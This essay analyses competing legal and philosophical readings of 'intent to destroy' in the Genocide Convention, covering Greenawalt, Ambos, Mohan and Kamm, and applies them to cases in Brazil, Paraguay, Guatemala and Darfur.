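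One could answer that a subordinate who knows of his leaders' aim is already guilty as an accomplice. Greenawalt finds this circular. Suppose A shoots villagers on the orders of B, who wants their people destroyed. B is guilty of genocide because of A's killings, and A is guilty because he knowingly helped B. A fired the gun, yet he is only an accomplice to a crime that B committed through him. This is awkward, but A is still convicted, so it is not a strong reason to change the law.

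Greenawalt's better argument concerns campaigns in which nobody clearly has the purpose of destroying a group. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed an estimated 1.5 million Cambodians, about a fifth of the population. They treated the Muslim Chams especially harshly, but they acted in the name of communism, and it is hard to show that they wanted to destroy the Chams as a group. The historian Ben Kiernan concluded that they did want this, partly because they often forced Chams to eat pork. Greenawalt thinks this shows only that they discriminated against the Chams. If no leader had special intent, subordinates cannot be accomplices to genocide either.

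### The conditions of Greenawalt's test

Greenawalt does not say that knowledge is enough by itself. To convict someone who lacks the purpose, prosecutors would have to prove all of the following:

- The accused is liable for an underlying act, and what he did was a crime in its own right. A killing has to be murder, for example. Otherwise a government could commit genocide by fighting a lawful war of attrition that decimates the enemy's population.
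- He acted "in furtherance of a campaign".
- The campaign targeted members of a protected group because of their group identity. He need not have chosen the victims or hated them, as long as he knew how others chose them. It would also not matter if the Bosnian Serb army killed Muslim men at Srebrenica only because it used "Muslim" as a stand-in for "enemy soldier".
- He knew that the campaign's "goal or manifest effect" was to destroy the group, in whole or in part.
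- He knew that the campaign seriously threatened the survival of the whole group or of a clearly defined segment, such as the Kurds of Iraq. Without this condition, a man who murders two people for their religion might count as knowingly destroying "part" of a group.

The words "manifest effect" make the biggest difference. If the test mentioned only the campaign's goal, somebody would still have to want the group destroyed. Because the test also covers the campaign's manifest effect, a leader who knew what the campaign was doing to the group could be guilty as a perpetrator even if everyone in it wanted something else. But the accused must actually know of that effect. Greenawalt contrasts his test with that of the sociologist Leo Kuper, who in 1985 would have found intent whenever a group's destruction was a foreseeable consequence.

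Greenawalt concedes that the targeting condition does not follow from the word "intent". He bases it on the phrase "killing members of the group" and on the drafters' concern with persecution. The condition fits poorly with his main reason for a knowledge standard, since the world loses a people's future contributions whether soldiers target them or a reservoir drowns them. He includes it to keep the definition of genocide from expanding, and he admits that the slippery-slope worry is most persuasive when nobody has selected the victims.

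### Knowledge of a collective plan

Hans Vest, a Swiss criminal lawyer, reached a similar result by separating the individual's act from the campaign it belongs to. As Ambos summarises him, a killer needs ordinary intent for the killing, while "intent to destroy" refers to the consequences of the whole campaign. The killer has intent to destroy if he is practically certain that the campaign will destroy the group.

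Claus Kress, a German specialist in international criminal law, requires less certainty about the outcome. He argues that, in the typical case, a low-level perpetrator must know that a collective genocidal attack is under way but needs only dolus eventualis about whether it will destroy at least part of the group. This standard suits a foot soldier, who can know a campaign's purpose without knowing whether it will succeed.

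In 2003 the lawyer John Jones proposed that genocidal intent belongs to the plan, and that a participant needs only to intend his own act and know the context. William Schabas defended the purpose-based reading in the first edition of his treatise on genocide (2000), but by the second edition (2009) he favoured judging both perpetrators and accomplices by what they knew of the plan or policy. Sangkul Kim wrote a book on the subject, *A Collective Theory of Genocidal Intent* (2016). According to Mohan's *Reframing Genocide* (2025), Kim notes that the usual readings treat "intent to destroy" as the accused's own mental state, and suggests an alternative.

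These theories still have to explain what makes the collective operation genocidal. One answer is that its leaders want the group destroyed, but then genocide still requires someone at the top to have that purpose. The other is that the operation will destroy the group, but then the leaders too could be guilty because of what they know.

### Ambos's division by rank

Ambos chooses the answer that requires purpose at the top. He agrees with Greenawalt that neither the text nor its history settles the question, but he does not want the same standard for everyone:

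- Top-level perpetrators, who plan the genocide and set it going, must have the purpose of destroying the group.
- Mid-level perpetrators must share that purpose. Ambos means people like Eichmann, whose organisational work the campaign could not do without. They do not kill anyone themselves, so he thinks they resemble the planners.
- Low-level perpetrators, the easily replaced foot soldiers, need only know that the planners have that purpose and that they themselves are taking part in the campaign.

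Ambos gives several reasons for the lower standard. In practice, genocide needs planners and an organisation, and a foot soldier's killings become part of it only because a plan exists. The soldier's role is close to that of an assistant, and courts already convict assistants who know of the genocidal aim, although Ambos would convict the soldier as a perpetrator. The crime of genocide also grew out of crimes against humanity, for which knowledge of the wider attack is enough. Finally, a man who kills in a campaign he knows is genocidal shows the same contempt for the targeted group whether or not he shares the campaign's aim.

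Ambos adds that a soldier cannot know that the group will be destroyed, because the destruction lies in the future and he can only hope for it or want it. This is plausible for a private in a long campaign, but not as a general rule. The Rome Statute itself refers to awareness that a consequence "will occur". A builder who fills a closed valley knows that the people in it will die, with as much certainty as anyone can have about the future.

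Research on perpetrators raises a different difficulty. Ambos compared his theory with this research in a chapter of *Collective Violence and International Criminal Justice*, edited by Smeulers (2010). The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes nine types of killer, including ideological, careerist, materialist and fearful ones. The psychologist Neil Kressel found that after the war Nazi leaders mostly attributed their actions to obedience, ambition and fear, and he thought these self-serving accounts might contain some truth. Ambos concludes that motivation seems to depend more on the person than on rank.

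He answers, correctly, that motive is not intent. But if there are careerists at every level, some leaders and officials will probably know about the destruction without wanting it, while some privates will want it. Suppose an official in Eichmann's post knows everything and cares only about promotion. Under Ambos's theory, the official is not a perpetrator, though he could be guilty of assisting one, while the guard who shoots the prisoners is a perpetrator even though he knows no more than the official does. Greenawalt's test would treat both as perpetrators, which seems more consistent.

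### Recklessness

Some proposals would require less than knowledge. Benjamin Whitaker, a British lawyer, revised Ruhashyankiko's study for the United Nations in 1985. He suggested that courts could infer intent from conduct so reckless or criminally negligent that one must assume the accused was aware of the consequences. He also wanted the Convention to say that a deliberate omission can be as culpable as an act. His suggestion about recklessness could be read as a rule of evidence, under which extreme recklessness helps to prove what someone knew. It could also lower the standard, since a court might "assume" awareness in a person who had only taken a risk.

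According to Ambos, the Austrian criminal lawyer Otto Triffterer considers dolus eventualis sufficient because he thinks it makes no difference whether a person aims at a group's destruction or merely accepts that it may happen. Triffterer also worries that special intent is too hard to prove. The Spanish scholar Alicia Gil Gil accepts dolus eventualis too, but she also requires a firm will to carry out the remaining killings, or at least knowledge that others intend to.

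Ambos rejects these proposals because they would change the character of the crime. Under Triffterer's standard, for example, the gambler could be guilty of genocide if he accepted that the villagers might drown. A government could face the same charge for approving a dangerous mine or an unsafe vaccine for a small people, even if it thought the people would probably be unharmed. Such conduct may be a serious crime, but few people would call it genocide.

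### Intent as a feature of society

Mohan drops the assumption that "intent to destroy" describes an individual's state of mind. She argues that genocide is a collective process, which individuals can plan or contribute to but cannot commit alone. Courts therefore have to speculate about whether one person intended something far beyond his own power, and choose between several possible motives. The trial judges in Jelisić's case thought his sadism counted against genocidal intent, while the Israeli court rejected Eichmann's claim that he was only a small cog. Mohan adds that governments use this uncertainty to avoid acting while a genocide is under way.

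In her view, the intent belongs to the "structural context", meaning the laws, institutions, norms and practices within which people act. She suggests that courts look for two kinds of structure. Repressive structures target a protected group by force, for example through widespread attacks on its homes and farms. Ideological structures stigmatise or dehumanise the group, or promote violence against it. Genocide exists when this context is present and someone commits an underlying act. To convict an individual, a court would have to find at least that he knowingly committed such an act within that context, but not that he or anyone else wanted the group destroyed.

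Mohan points out that Article II covers acts "committed with intent" without specifying whose intent. This is her weakest argument, because criminal codes routinely use "with intent to" for the intent of the person who acts. In a law against entering a house "with intent to steal," for example, the intent is the intruder's, not society's.

She attributes aims to structures only in the sense that their patterns tend towards some end, which an observer can identify without asking what anyone wants. But observers also need a way to tell an aim from a side effect. An economy that steadily destroys a people because their land is profitable has a clear pattern, but it is debatable whether their destruction is its aim. Mohan's requirement of a hostile ideology helps with this, though it means a society could destroy a people through indifference without committing genocide.

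### The case for keeping purpose

Most people would say that the regretful builder intends to generate electricity and knows that the villagers will die, not that he floods the valley "with intent to destroy" them. Ambos concedes that the French and Spanish texts, "l'intention de détruire" and "intención de destruir", also seem at first sight to suggest purpose. Ordinary meaning is therefore a good argument for the purpose-based reading, but not a conclusive one, because legislators have defined the required intent differently. The United States wrote "specific intent" into its genocide statute, while the United Kingdom's International Criminal Court Act of 2001 defines intention, including for genocide, to cover awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

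The structure of the crime also supports requiring purpose. The lone racist in Ambos's example cannot know that his killings will destroy the community, because they are too few to do so. Only his aim makes the murders genocide. Supporters of a knowledge standard therefore need more than the one definition of "intent to destroy" that Article II contains. They need one for people who aim at destruction and another for people who foresee it.

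Greenawalt's case rests on ambiguity, but Article 22 of the Rome Statute resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused. It also requires judges to construe definitions strictly and forbids them to extend a crime by analogy. Ambos replies that when the wording does not fix the limits of a crime, judges have to consult its structure and purpose. That is reasonable, but any doubt that remains afterwards should still help the defendant. The principle is especially strong for conduct that took place after courts had publicly said that genocide requires purpose, because people are entitled to rely on what the courts say a crime is.

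Another worry is that genocide would lose its separate identity, since extermination and persecution are already crimes against humanity. Ambos fears that a general knowledge standard would turn persecution into genocide and encourage political accusations. Greenawalt answers that the threat to a group's survival sets genocide apart. His test requires the accused to know what will happen to the group, whereas a crime against humanity requires him to know only that his act belongs to a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. This keeps the two crimes distinct, so the worry is not decisive against Greenawalt's version, though it has more force against a recklessness standard.

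The case law is the most serious obstacle to the proposal. In 2005 the trial judges in Vidoje Blagojević's case said it was "not sufficient" that a perpetrator knew his crime would "inevitably or likely" destroy the group. In 2008 Bosnia's state court held that genocidal intent can only result from "a deliberate and conscious aim". A United Nations commission on Darfur required in 2005 that the perpetrator both desire the group's destruction and know that his acts would cause it. Mohan replies that courts have not followed their own standard consistently. She quotes a 2024 article by Greenawalt, who finds the reasoning and results in actual cases "hard to square" with their general statements of law. But courts can apply a rule badly without replacing it, and these courts stated the rule clearly.

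Together, these arguments show that the purpose-based reading is the better account of current law. They are less convincing as a defence of what the law should be, because they do not explain why a man who runs a death camp for the sake of his career deserves a lesser label than a colleague who believes in the cause.

### A leader who directs no campaign

Now suppose the regretful builder is a head of government. He still wants only electricity and is certain that the villagers will drown. Nobody picked the valley because of who lives there, and neither the state nor the press is hostile to the villagers. The table shows whether he would be guilty of genocide as a perpetrator, and whether a soldier would be. The soldier kills members of a group on the orders of leaders who want to destroy it. He knows their aim but does not share it.

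| Proposal | The soldier | The head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Greenawalt | Yes | No, because nobody targeted the villagers |
| Vest | Yes, if he is practically certain that the campaign will destroy the group | Unclear |
| Kress | Yes, if he also accepts that the group may be destroyed | No, because there is no genocidal attack |
| Ambos | Yes | No, because a leader must have the purpose |
| Mohan | Yes, if the society is hostile to the group in the way she describes | No, because this society is not |
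| Whitaker | Yes | Yes |
| Triffterer | Yes | Yes |

Kim is not in the table because the result under a collective theory depends on what makes an operation genocidal. Vest's result is unclear for the same reason. His phrase about practical certainty describes the head of government well, but he was writing about people who take part in a genocidal campaign. If a campaign is genocidal only when somebody wants the group destroyed, building the dam is not a genocidal campaign.

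The head of government meets every condition of Greenawalt's test except targeting. He knows that the whole group will die, and drowning people knowingly is murder in many legal systems. Suppose instead that his cabinet chose this valley over an equally good one because it thought these people's lives mattered less. They would then die partly because of their group identity, and Greenawalt could argue that the project targeted them, although it is doubtful whether a single dam is a "campaign". If it is, the head of government could be guilty even though nobody wanted the group to disappear.

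Greenawalt's test can therefore apply to leaders as well as subordinates. The ICC judges who considered the arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir in 2009 overlooked this. They thought the knowledge-based approach would matter only for low- and mid-level perpetrators, and so was irrelevant at their court.

Ambos would not convict the head of government even if the cabinet had chosen the valley out of contempt, unless it also wanted the people gone. In his example of an army that wants to control a region, the army intends the local people's destruction, as the clearer does, if that is its means of gaining control. He says the situation is different if their destruction is only an "unwelcome side-effect". The workers who build the dam would not be guilty either, because Ambos requires them to know that the planners have genocidal purpose, and here the planners have none.

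He is stricter about people who assist others. He imagines a company that works forced labourers from one group to death, and argues that its profit motive alone should not excuse it from liability. But he treats the company as an accomplice, so his argument applies only if someone else wanted the group destroyed.

Mohan's answer would change if the villagers belonged to a persecuted minority, with police raiding their homes and newspapers calling them vermin. The head of government would then knowingly be killing them within a genocidal context, and he could be guilty of genocide even if he disliked the persecution and had no part in it. A leader with the same thoughts in a tolerant country would not be guilty. This is a strange way to judge a person's guilt, though it makes more sense if the main aim is to identify genocide early and prevent it.

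The head of government would be guilty under both Whitaker's and Triffterer's standards, but the gambler could also be guilty under Triffterer's and might be under Whitaker's. When nobody has targeted the group, none of the proposals in the table clearly covers a leader who is certain that the group will die while excluding one who only takes that risk. The British statute comes closest, because its definition of intention covers the head of government but not the gambler, who does not think that the villagers' deaths "will occur". An English judge would still have to decide whether that definition applies to the intent to destroy the group or only to the killings.

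## Peoples destroyed for land or military victory: was their destruction intended?

In September 1969 Brazil told the United Nations that crimes against its indigenous peoples were not genocide, because the criminals had only wanted land. Other governments have since given similar answers, citing economic development or the defeat of a rebellion as their real aim. Whether such an answer works depends on whether the killing was a means to that aim. The villagers' deaths did nothing for the regretful builder, but someone who shoots people to take the land they live on is using the killing to get it.

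### Brazil's reply to the United Nations

In 1967 and 1968 a Brazilian prosecutor, Jader de Figueiredo, investigated the state agency that was supposed to protect indigenous peoples. Survival International's *'Lost' report exposes Brazilian Indian genocide* describes some of his findings. Attackers in a small plane threw dynamite onto a village of the Cinta Larga people, killing thirty and leaving two survivors. Killers poisoned hundreds of other people with sugar laced with arsenic. Figueiredo's report led to a judicial enquiry and accusations against 134 people. In 1969 the British writer Norman Lewis published an article about the report in the *Sunday Times*, titled "Genocide".

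Brazil replied that the criminals had never eliminated the Indians as an ethnic or cultural group. It also said the criminals had acted for "exclusively economic reasons", to take their victims' land, and so lacked the "special malice" of genocide. Leo Kuper quoted the reply in his book *Genocide* (1981) and complained that the requirement of intent gave governments a ready way to deny guilt.

The first claim is weak because killers can have genocidal intent without succeeding or aiming at the whole group. The fact that some people survived can still be evidence of what the killers wanted. *Revised and updated report on the question of the prevention and punishment* (Whitaker, 1985) treats the proportion of a group that someone destroys or tries to destroy as strong evidence of intent. But the proportion depends on which group one counts. Thirty deaths are a tiny fraction of Brazil's indigenous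 population but could be a large fraction of the Cinta Larga.

The second claim is mistaken because motive and intent are different. In *Proving Genocidal Intent*, Park includes economic gain and military advantage among the motives that do not negate specific intent. A government that destroys an ethnic group only to win an election still intends to destroy it.

The foreseeability standard Kuper proposes is broader than these crimes require. A man who hands out poisoned sugar intends to kill. The purpose-based reading can cover him if the deaths were his means of getting the land and he sought to destroy at least part of the group.

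### The counterfactual test

In *Intention and Genocide*, the American philosopher Kamm (2025) suggests a counterfactual test for telling means from side effects. News coverage of the war in Gaza prompted the article, but all its cases are hypothetical. The test applies when someone expects an act to produce a certain outcome. If learning that the act would not produce it would give him some reason to drop the act, or to switch to another that would, then he intends the outcome. If learning this would make no difference to his reasons, he only foresees the outcome, even if he is certain of it.

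Under the test, someone can intend to destroy a group even if he would still act knowing that the group would survive. Suppose a general attacks a town both to capture it and to destroy the people who live there. He might attack even if he knew that the people would escape, because he would still get the town. But he still intends to destroy them, since their escape would remove one of his reasons for attacking.

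A government's reasons are hard to find out, but its choices can reveal some of them. Kamm imagines an army that replaces a strategy that would spare an ethnic group with one that destroys it, although the new strategy is no more effective militarily. The switch shows that the army wants the destruction, even though each attack also has a military use. Records of meetings can also be evidence of intent if they show officials counting a group's likely survival as a drawback. Evidence is harder to interpret when there is another discreditable explanation. For example, if a leader orders militarily useless bombing to prolong a war and stay in office, the bombing's uselessness is weaker evidence of a wish to destroy the people being bombed.

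Intention in this sense does not depend on how likely the result is. In an example Kamm borrows from the legal scholar Charles Fried, a man aims a rusty gun that will probably not fire. If it does fire and kills the target, he has killed intentionally. So a man who builds a dam in the hope of drowning the villagers intends their deaths, even if his engineers put the chance of that at 25%. The gambler does not intend their deaths, because he builds at the same odds without hoping they will drown.

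### Applying the test to Brazil

A land-grabber who hands out sugar laced with arsenic to clear people off their land intends them to die, because he would have no reason to hand it out if he learned the arsenic was harmless. This is true even if he feels no hatred and would have paid them to leave had they been willing.

The test must also establish what he meant the deaths to achieve. If he wants to kill everyone on the land, he intends to destroy that community. If he wants to kill ten people so that the other ninety run away, he intends ten murders and an expulsion. On the courts' reading, he does not then intend to destroy the group unless those ten count as a substantial part of it. Antônio Junqueira, the head of the rubber company behind the Cinta Larga attack, reportedly called the Indians parasites and said it was time to finish them off, and if he did say that, he wanted more than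 to frighten them.

Later Brazilian courts did not treat an economic setting as a defence. In 1993 gold miners on Yanomami land, near the Venezuelan border, attacked a Yanomami group at Haximu after killings on both sides. They killed women, children and elderly people. A federal judge convicted five miners of genocide in 1996, and Brazil's Supreme Federal Court upheld the convictions in 2006. Debates Indígenas' *Decolonizing genocide in Brazil* identifies the "subjective element of malice" as a continuing obstacle to proving genocide in other cases.

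Some of the harm to indigenous peoples in Brazil was much more like the regretful builder's dam. Fifth Estate's *Indian Genocide*, a polemical article from 1976, quotes José Costa Cavalcanti, a former interior minister, defending the policy of integrating Indians into the national economy. Without it, he warned, "the process of development will not leave one Indian alive in his own habitat". He was predicting that people would disappear because of roads, farms and mines that others were building for different reasons. If the Indians had survived, the builders would have had no reason to stop, so on Kamm's test their disappearance was a side effect.

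Cavalcanti offered integration as the way to prevent that outcome. *Whispers of genocide* (Roriz and Nagamine, 2025) finds the same approach in the legal arguments of Brazil's dictatorship, which spoke of "civilising" indigenous people and ignored the accusations of genocide. Such a policy can deliberately end a people's separate way of life. But international courts have mostly required an intent to destroy a group physically or biologically. Under that standard, a government's wish for every member to live on as an ordinary Brazilian does not by itself amount to the special intent.

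### The Aché of Paraguay

According to TRIAL International's *Former Paraguayan officials*, the Aché were killed and arbitrarily detained under Alfredo Stroessner, who ruled Paraguay from 1954 to 1989, as part of an effort to expel them from land rich in natural resources. In *The Aché Indians*, the German anthropologist Münzel (1973) accused Paraguayans of exterminating the Aché who still lived in the forest and of selling captives. Survival International's *South American tribe sues over historic genocide* reports that beatings and rape were common on the government reservation where other Aché lived, that countless people died there of respiratory diseases, and that the director of the Native Affairs Department himself sold Aché as slaves. Estimates of the share of the Aché who died range from 38% to 85%.

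Paraguay's defence minister, General Marcial Samaniego, acknowledged the attacks on the Aché but said that although there were victims and victimizers, there was no "intent", and so no genocide. On his account, the purpose was economic development. Richard Arens, an American lawyer who investigated the case and edited the book *Genocide in Paraguay* (1976), replied that Paraguayans regarded the Aché as inferior and as inconvenient to industry and agriculture, and that genocide rested on those two perceptions. His reply explains why some people wanted the Aché gone and felt free to kill them, but it does not by itself show that anyone chose to destroy the Aché instead of driving them away.

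Others doubted that there had been a genocide. In 1980 the anthropologists David Maybury-Lewis and James Howe published a report for Cultural Survival, an American organisation that defends indigenous rights. According to Reed and Renshaw's *The Aché and Guaraní*, the report found no explicit policy of extermination but found that the government had failed to protect the Aché. Cultural Survival has attributed the deaths to wider social and economic forces. Survival International accused it of denying a genocide and of relying partly on the word of a Peace Corps volunteer. Whitaker sided with the critics in 1985 and listed the massacre of the Aché among the genocides of the twentieth century.

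The two sides were partly talking about different deaths. A hunter who shoots Aché families so that loggers can work undisturbed intends to kill them, because shooting serves his purpose only if he hits them. If he and his companions mean to leave no Aché alive in the forest, they intend to destroy at least that part of the people, and Samaniego's appeal to development is no defence. But hunters also captured Aché and sold them, which suggests that some cared more about emptying the forest than about killing. Forcing captured children to live among another people could still be an underlying act of genocide.

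The deaths from disease are harder to classify. It depends on whether the officials in charge would have had any reason to change what they were doing if the Aché on the reservation had recovered. If they neglected the sick because medicine cost money, they probably would not, and the deaths were a side effect of cruel indifference. If they withheld medicine so that fewer Aché would be left, they intended the deaths. Kamm reads the clause on conditions of life as including a deliberate failure to provide food and medical care, so the officials would not be cleared just because they shot no one. They could have intended the deaths without a written extermination policy, but somebody would have to prove it.

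No court has done so. In April 2014 the Aché brought a case in Argentina, represented by the Spanish jurist Baltasar Garzón. CounterVortex's *Paraguay* reports that they did not expect justice at home, so they relied on universal jurisdiction, which lets a country try grave crimes committed elsewhere. TRIAL International dates the complaint to 2013 and records that the case was dismissed in 2017.

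### The Ixil trials in Guatemala

The Ixil are a Mayan people in Guatemala's western highlands. In the early 1980s left-wing guerrillas relied on Mayan villages for food, recruits and information, and army officers believed that almost all Ixil supported the guerrillas. General Efraín Ríos Montt took power in a coup in March 1982 and ruled for seventeen months. Soldiers burned Ixil villages and crops and killed people of all ages, including infants. A United Nations-backed truth commission concluded in 1999 that the army had razed 70% to 90% of the villages in the Ixil area and had committed acts of genocide. It accepted that the army wanted to defeat the guerrillas, but held that a military motive is compatible with an intent to destroy a group.

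On 10 May 2013 a court in Guatemala City convicted Ríos Montt of genocide and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 80 years in prison. The judges found that soldiers under his command had killed at least 1,771 Ixil. In its plans, the army had treated the Ixil as an internal enemy because it believed they supported the guerrillas, and the judges concluded that it set out to destroy them for that reason. Ten days later the Constitutional Court annulled the conviction by three votes to two because of procedural errors, without deciding whether the trial judges were right about intent.

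Ríos Montt died in April 2018, before his retrial finished. On 26 September 2018 a different panel unanimously found that the army had committed genocide against the Ixil. It acquitted the remaining defendant, José Mauricio Rodríguez Sánchez, Ríos Montt's former head of military intelligence, by two votes to one. The majority was not satisfied that he was responsible for the crimes. Two panels therefore accepted that the army had the special intent, although no conviction from either trial stands.

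Defenders of the army say it was fighting the guerrillas, not the Ixil. Their best evidence is that it offered amnesties, drafted Ixil men into civil patrols, and gave many of those who surrendered food and housing in guarded settlements. An army that wants a people dead does not usually do these things. This suggests that the army ultimately wanted control, and that it would have had much less reason to attack the Ixil if all of them had obeyed it in March 1982.

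People can intend to kill even when killing is only a means of gaining control. In July 1982 Ríos Montt's press secretary, Francisco Bianchi, told *The New York Times* that soldiers had to kill Indians because the Indians were collaborating with subversion. On that account, soldiers killed villagers to deprive the guerrillas of support, and a massacre would have failed if the villagers had survived and stayed where they were. Babies cannot collaborate with guerrillas, so soldiers who kill them along with adults are treating the whole community as the enemy.

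The evidence suggests that the army set out to destroy many Ixil communities and later decided it could control the survivors. If those communities were a substantial part of the Ixil, that aim is enough to count as intent to destroy the group "in part". The later resettlement gives reason to doubt that the army wanted to kill every Ixil, but prosecutors did not need to prove that it did.

### The commission on Darfur

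In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms against the government. Government forces and allied militias known as the Janjaweed responded by attacking villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. Travis puts the number of deaths from causes related to the violence of 2004 to 2008 at up to 300,000. The United States government called the attacks genocide in September 2004. A United Nations commission under Antonio Cassese disagreed in January 2005.

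The commission accepted that the victims could be a protected group and that the attackers had committed the kinds of acts the Convention lists. But it thought that the central authorities, at least, lacked the special intent. In its view, the people who planned the attacks wanted to drive villagers from their homes, mainly to fight the rebels. Myanmar later made a similar argument about counter-insurgency in its defence before the ICJ.

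The commission's reasons mostly concerned people the attackers could have killed but did not. In some villages, the attackers executed men they took for rebels and left others alive. Survivors gathered in camps, where the government generally let aid organisations bring food, water and medicine. The commission also described a robbery in which a man gave up 200 camels and lived, while his younger brother was shot dead when he resisted the theft of his only camel. The commission reasoned that if the robbers had wanted to destroy the brothers' group, they would have killed both men.

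The robbery is good evidence of what the robbers wanted but not of what the government wanted, since a planner can want a people destroyed even if some of the men he sends mainly want to steal camels. The selective killing of men does not settle much either, since the ICTY found genocide at Srebrenica, where the killers also singled out men. The camps are better evidence that the government did not seek the people's destruction. Hundreds of thousands of survivors were within its reach, and it could have stopped their food. It mostly let the aid through, so it probably did not regard their survival as a failure.

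This conclusion applied only to the government's policy and was based on the evidence available in early 2005. The commission said that particular officials or fighters might have had genocidal intent and left that question to a court. In 2009, ICC judges refused to include genocide in their first arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir. They added it in a second warrant in July 2010, after an appeal ruling that they had demanded too much proof for an arrest warrant. The second warrant does not contradict the commission, because a warrant needs only reasonable grounds.

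Travis challenges the contrast between driving people out and destroying them. He would allow judges to infer genocidal intent when an ethnic cleansing campaign left the group without a viable homeland "in which to exist and thrive", even if most members escaped. His test changes what "destroy" covers but still requires that destruction be the purpose. The commission found that the planners in Darfur wanted to remove people from their homeland. If ruining a homeland can destroy a group, that finding is strong evidence of genocidal intent. The judges in Krstić's case took a narrower view, holding that his wish to expel the Muslims of Srebrenica was not a wish to destroy them.

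### Acting because people will die

Kamm thinks an effect can meet the counterfactual test for intention without being intended. Suppose an air force plans to bomb a munitions factory and expects to kill civilians nearby. The raid is worthwhile only if the factory stays out of use, which it will because the surviving townspeople will be too busy grieving to rebuild it quickly. If the air force learned that no civilians would die, it would call off the raid, so according to the test it intends the deaths.

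Kamm rejects that result. She argues that the air force bombs *because* the deaths will happen, but not *in order to* make them happen. She compares someone who decides to go on living because he will not be in pain, but who does not stay alive in order to avoid pain. To separate the two, she adds a second question: if the bombs destroyed the factory but the civilians unexpectedly survived, would the air force do anything more to kill them, supposing it could do so easily, safely and in secret? If it would not, then it did not intend their deaths.

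The distinction comes from Kamm's earlier work on the trolley problem, which Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) examines. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards them, but the body of a person standing on the loop will stop it. Kamm says that turning the trolley deals with the first threat and creates a second, since the trolley now approaches the five from another direction. The bystander turns it because hitting the one person will deal with the second threat, but his aim is to remove the first.

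In a hypothetical case, a company wants to open a mine beside a small, isolated people. It expects its workers to bring measles, which will kill the entire people. It would not open the mine if it expected survivors, because they would block the road. The company intends to destroy the people under the first version of Kamm's test, but not under the corrected version, provided that it would do nothing more to kill them if they turned out to be immune. Its position is much worse than the regretful builder's, because its plan depends on the deaths. Many judges would probably say that it was using the measles to clear the road, in which case the purpose-based reading would cover it.

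Kamm's second question also has a weakness as evidence, because someone may be willing to kill in one way and not in another. A poisoner whose victim survives may lose his nerve, or find that he cannot use a knife, but he still meant the poison to kill. A refusal to do more therefore counts against an earlier intention without disproving it. A willingness to do more is more informative, because killers who return to a village to find the people they missed are unlikely to have killed the others by accident.

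Neither question easily handles a builder who, unlike the regretful one, dislikes the villagers and regards their deaths as a bonus, but would have built the same dam if the valley had been empty. Kamm insists that hating people does not mean intending every harm one causes them. Yet if the villagers were going to survive, this builder would lose something he wanted, which might count as "some reason" to build elsewhere. Kamm's example of the army that switches strategy offers a practical test, which is to imagine that he has two equally good sites. If he would toss a coin, he only welcomes the deaths, but he is aiming at them if he would choose this site because people would die there.

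### The closeness problem

A defendant can exploit the counterfactual test by describing what he wanted very narrowly. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps a party of explorers behind him. They blow him up with dynamite. Foot asked whether they could say that they wanted only to clear the entrance, and that his death was an unfortunate consequence of blowing him to pieces. They would not have minded if he had somehow survived the explosion, so the test would suggest that they did not intend his death.

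Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because the death seems too close to the act for anyone to intend one without the other. The same argument can be made in every case of killing for land or victory. The land-grabber in Brazil can say that he wanted an empty forest and would have been content if the people had reappeared alive in Portugal. A Guatemalan officer can say that he only needed the villagers to stop feeding guerrillas. Even the clearer can say that he intended only to get the villagers off his site, not to kill them. If these answers are sound, almost the only people who intend to kill are those who value death for itself.

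One mistake in these answers is changing too much of the story. If we ask what the land-grabber would think had his victims vanished to Portugal, we remove their deaths but keep the empty land those deaths produced. The proper question is what he would think if the arsenic had not worked and the people were still living there. He would think his plan had failed. This test works for most real cases, but not for Foot's cave, because a man blown to pieces would not ordinarily survive.

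Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues more generally that an agent cannot decide privately what his intentional act was. For Chappell, the best criterion is our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing. Handing out arsenic in sugar counts as poisoning people, however the poisoner describes it to himself. A jury would reason in roughly the same way. The weakness of this criterion is that a society can share a bad description. When officials call massacres "pacification", everyone around them may agree, so a court would have to rely on a wider understanding than theirs.

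A charge of genocide gives the defendant another chance to describe his aim narrowly. The man clearing the land might admit that he wanted all 4,000 villagers dead but deny that he wanted to destroy their people. This denial is weaker if the villagers are the whole people, because killing them all is destroying the people. It is stronger when the dead are a small part of a large group. A man who kills a dozen landowners for their farms may know that they all belong to one ethnic group without having any aim that concerns the group. A defendant could still argue, under the words "as such", that he would have killed anyone on the land.

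The regretful builder does not need a narrow description, since every step he takes is part of making electricity. If the idea of closeness were stretched to cover any certain result of an act, flooding an inhabited valley would be the same act as drowning its inhabitants. That would abolish the distinction between means and side effects and in effect adopt the knowledge-based reading.

### Whether the crime should depend on intention

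After explaining how to find genocidal intent, Kamm argues that it should not be what makes an act a crime. She imagines soldiers whose country is under unjust attack. To defend it, they need to bomb enemy troops, which will also kill civilians, though not so many that the bombing would be unjustified. The civilians are a large part of an ethnic group. The soldiers are too lazy to act just to defend their country, but they drop the bomb because they want to destroy that group, and they use defense as a pretext. Kamm thinks the bombing is still permissible because the facts that justify it don't depend on the soldiers' intentions.

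She gives the parallel of a bystander who sees someone attacking an innocent person in the street. He can stop the attack only by injuring the attacker, which is dangerous enough that he has no duty to help. He steps in only because he recognises the attacker as an enemy and wants to hurt him. His motives are ugly, but it would be strange to say that he should have let the attack continue.

She proposes revising the Convention so that it does not criminalise acts done with genocidal intent when other factors justify them. Courts could then focus on whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, and would have less need to work out what anyone was thinking. She accepts that genocidal intent might still make an already criminal act more serious.

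The Convention may not conflict with this view as much as she suggests. Where the English text of Article II has "killing members of the group", the equally authentic French text has "meurtre" (murder), and the judges in Akayesu's case preferred the French word as more precise. If the underlying act has to be murder, soldiers who kill lawfully in battle have not committed it, so those killings are not genocide, whatever the soldiers intended. A court could therefore acquit Kamm's lazy soldiers without any revision to the Convention. The other underlying acts are less clear, but judges could read them in a similar way.

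Kamm's argument is more persuasive as an account of what the special intent adds. In the cases from Brazil, Paraguay, Guatemala and Darfur, we can see that shooting or poisoning villagers is a serious crime without knowing the killers' purpose. Kamm quotes the American law professor Adil Haque, who says that intent "determines the names that the law gives" to unlawful conduct, including genocide. She replies that genocide is more than a name because the Convention treats it as a separate crime.

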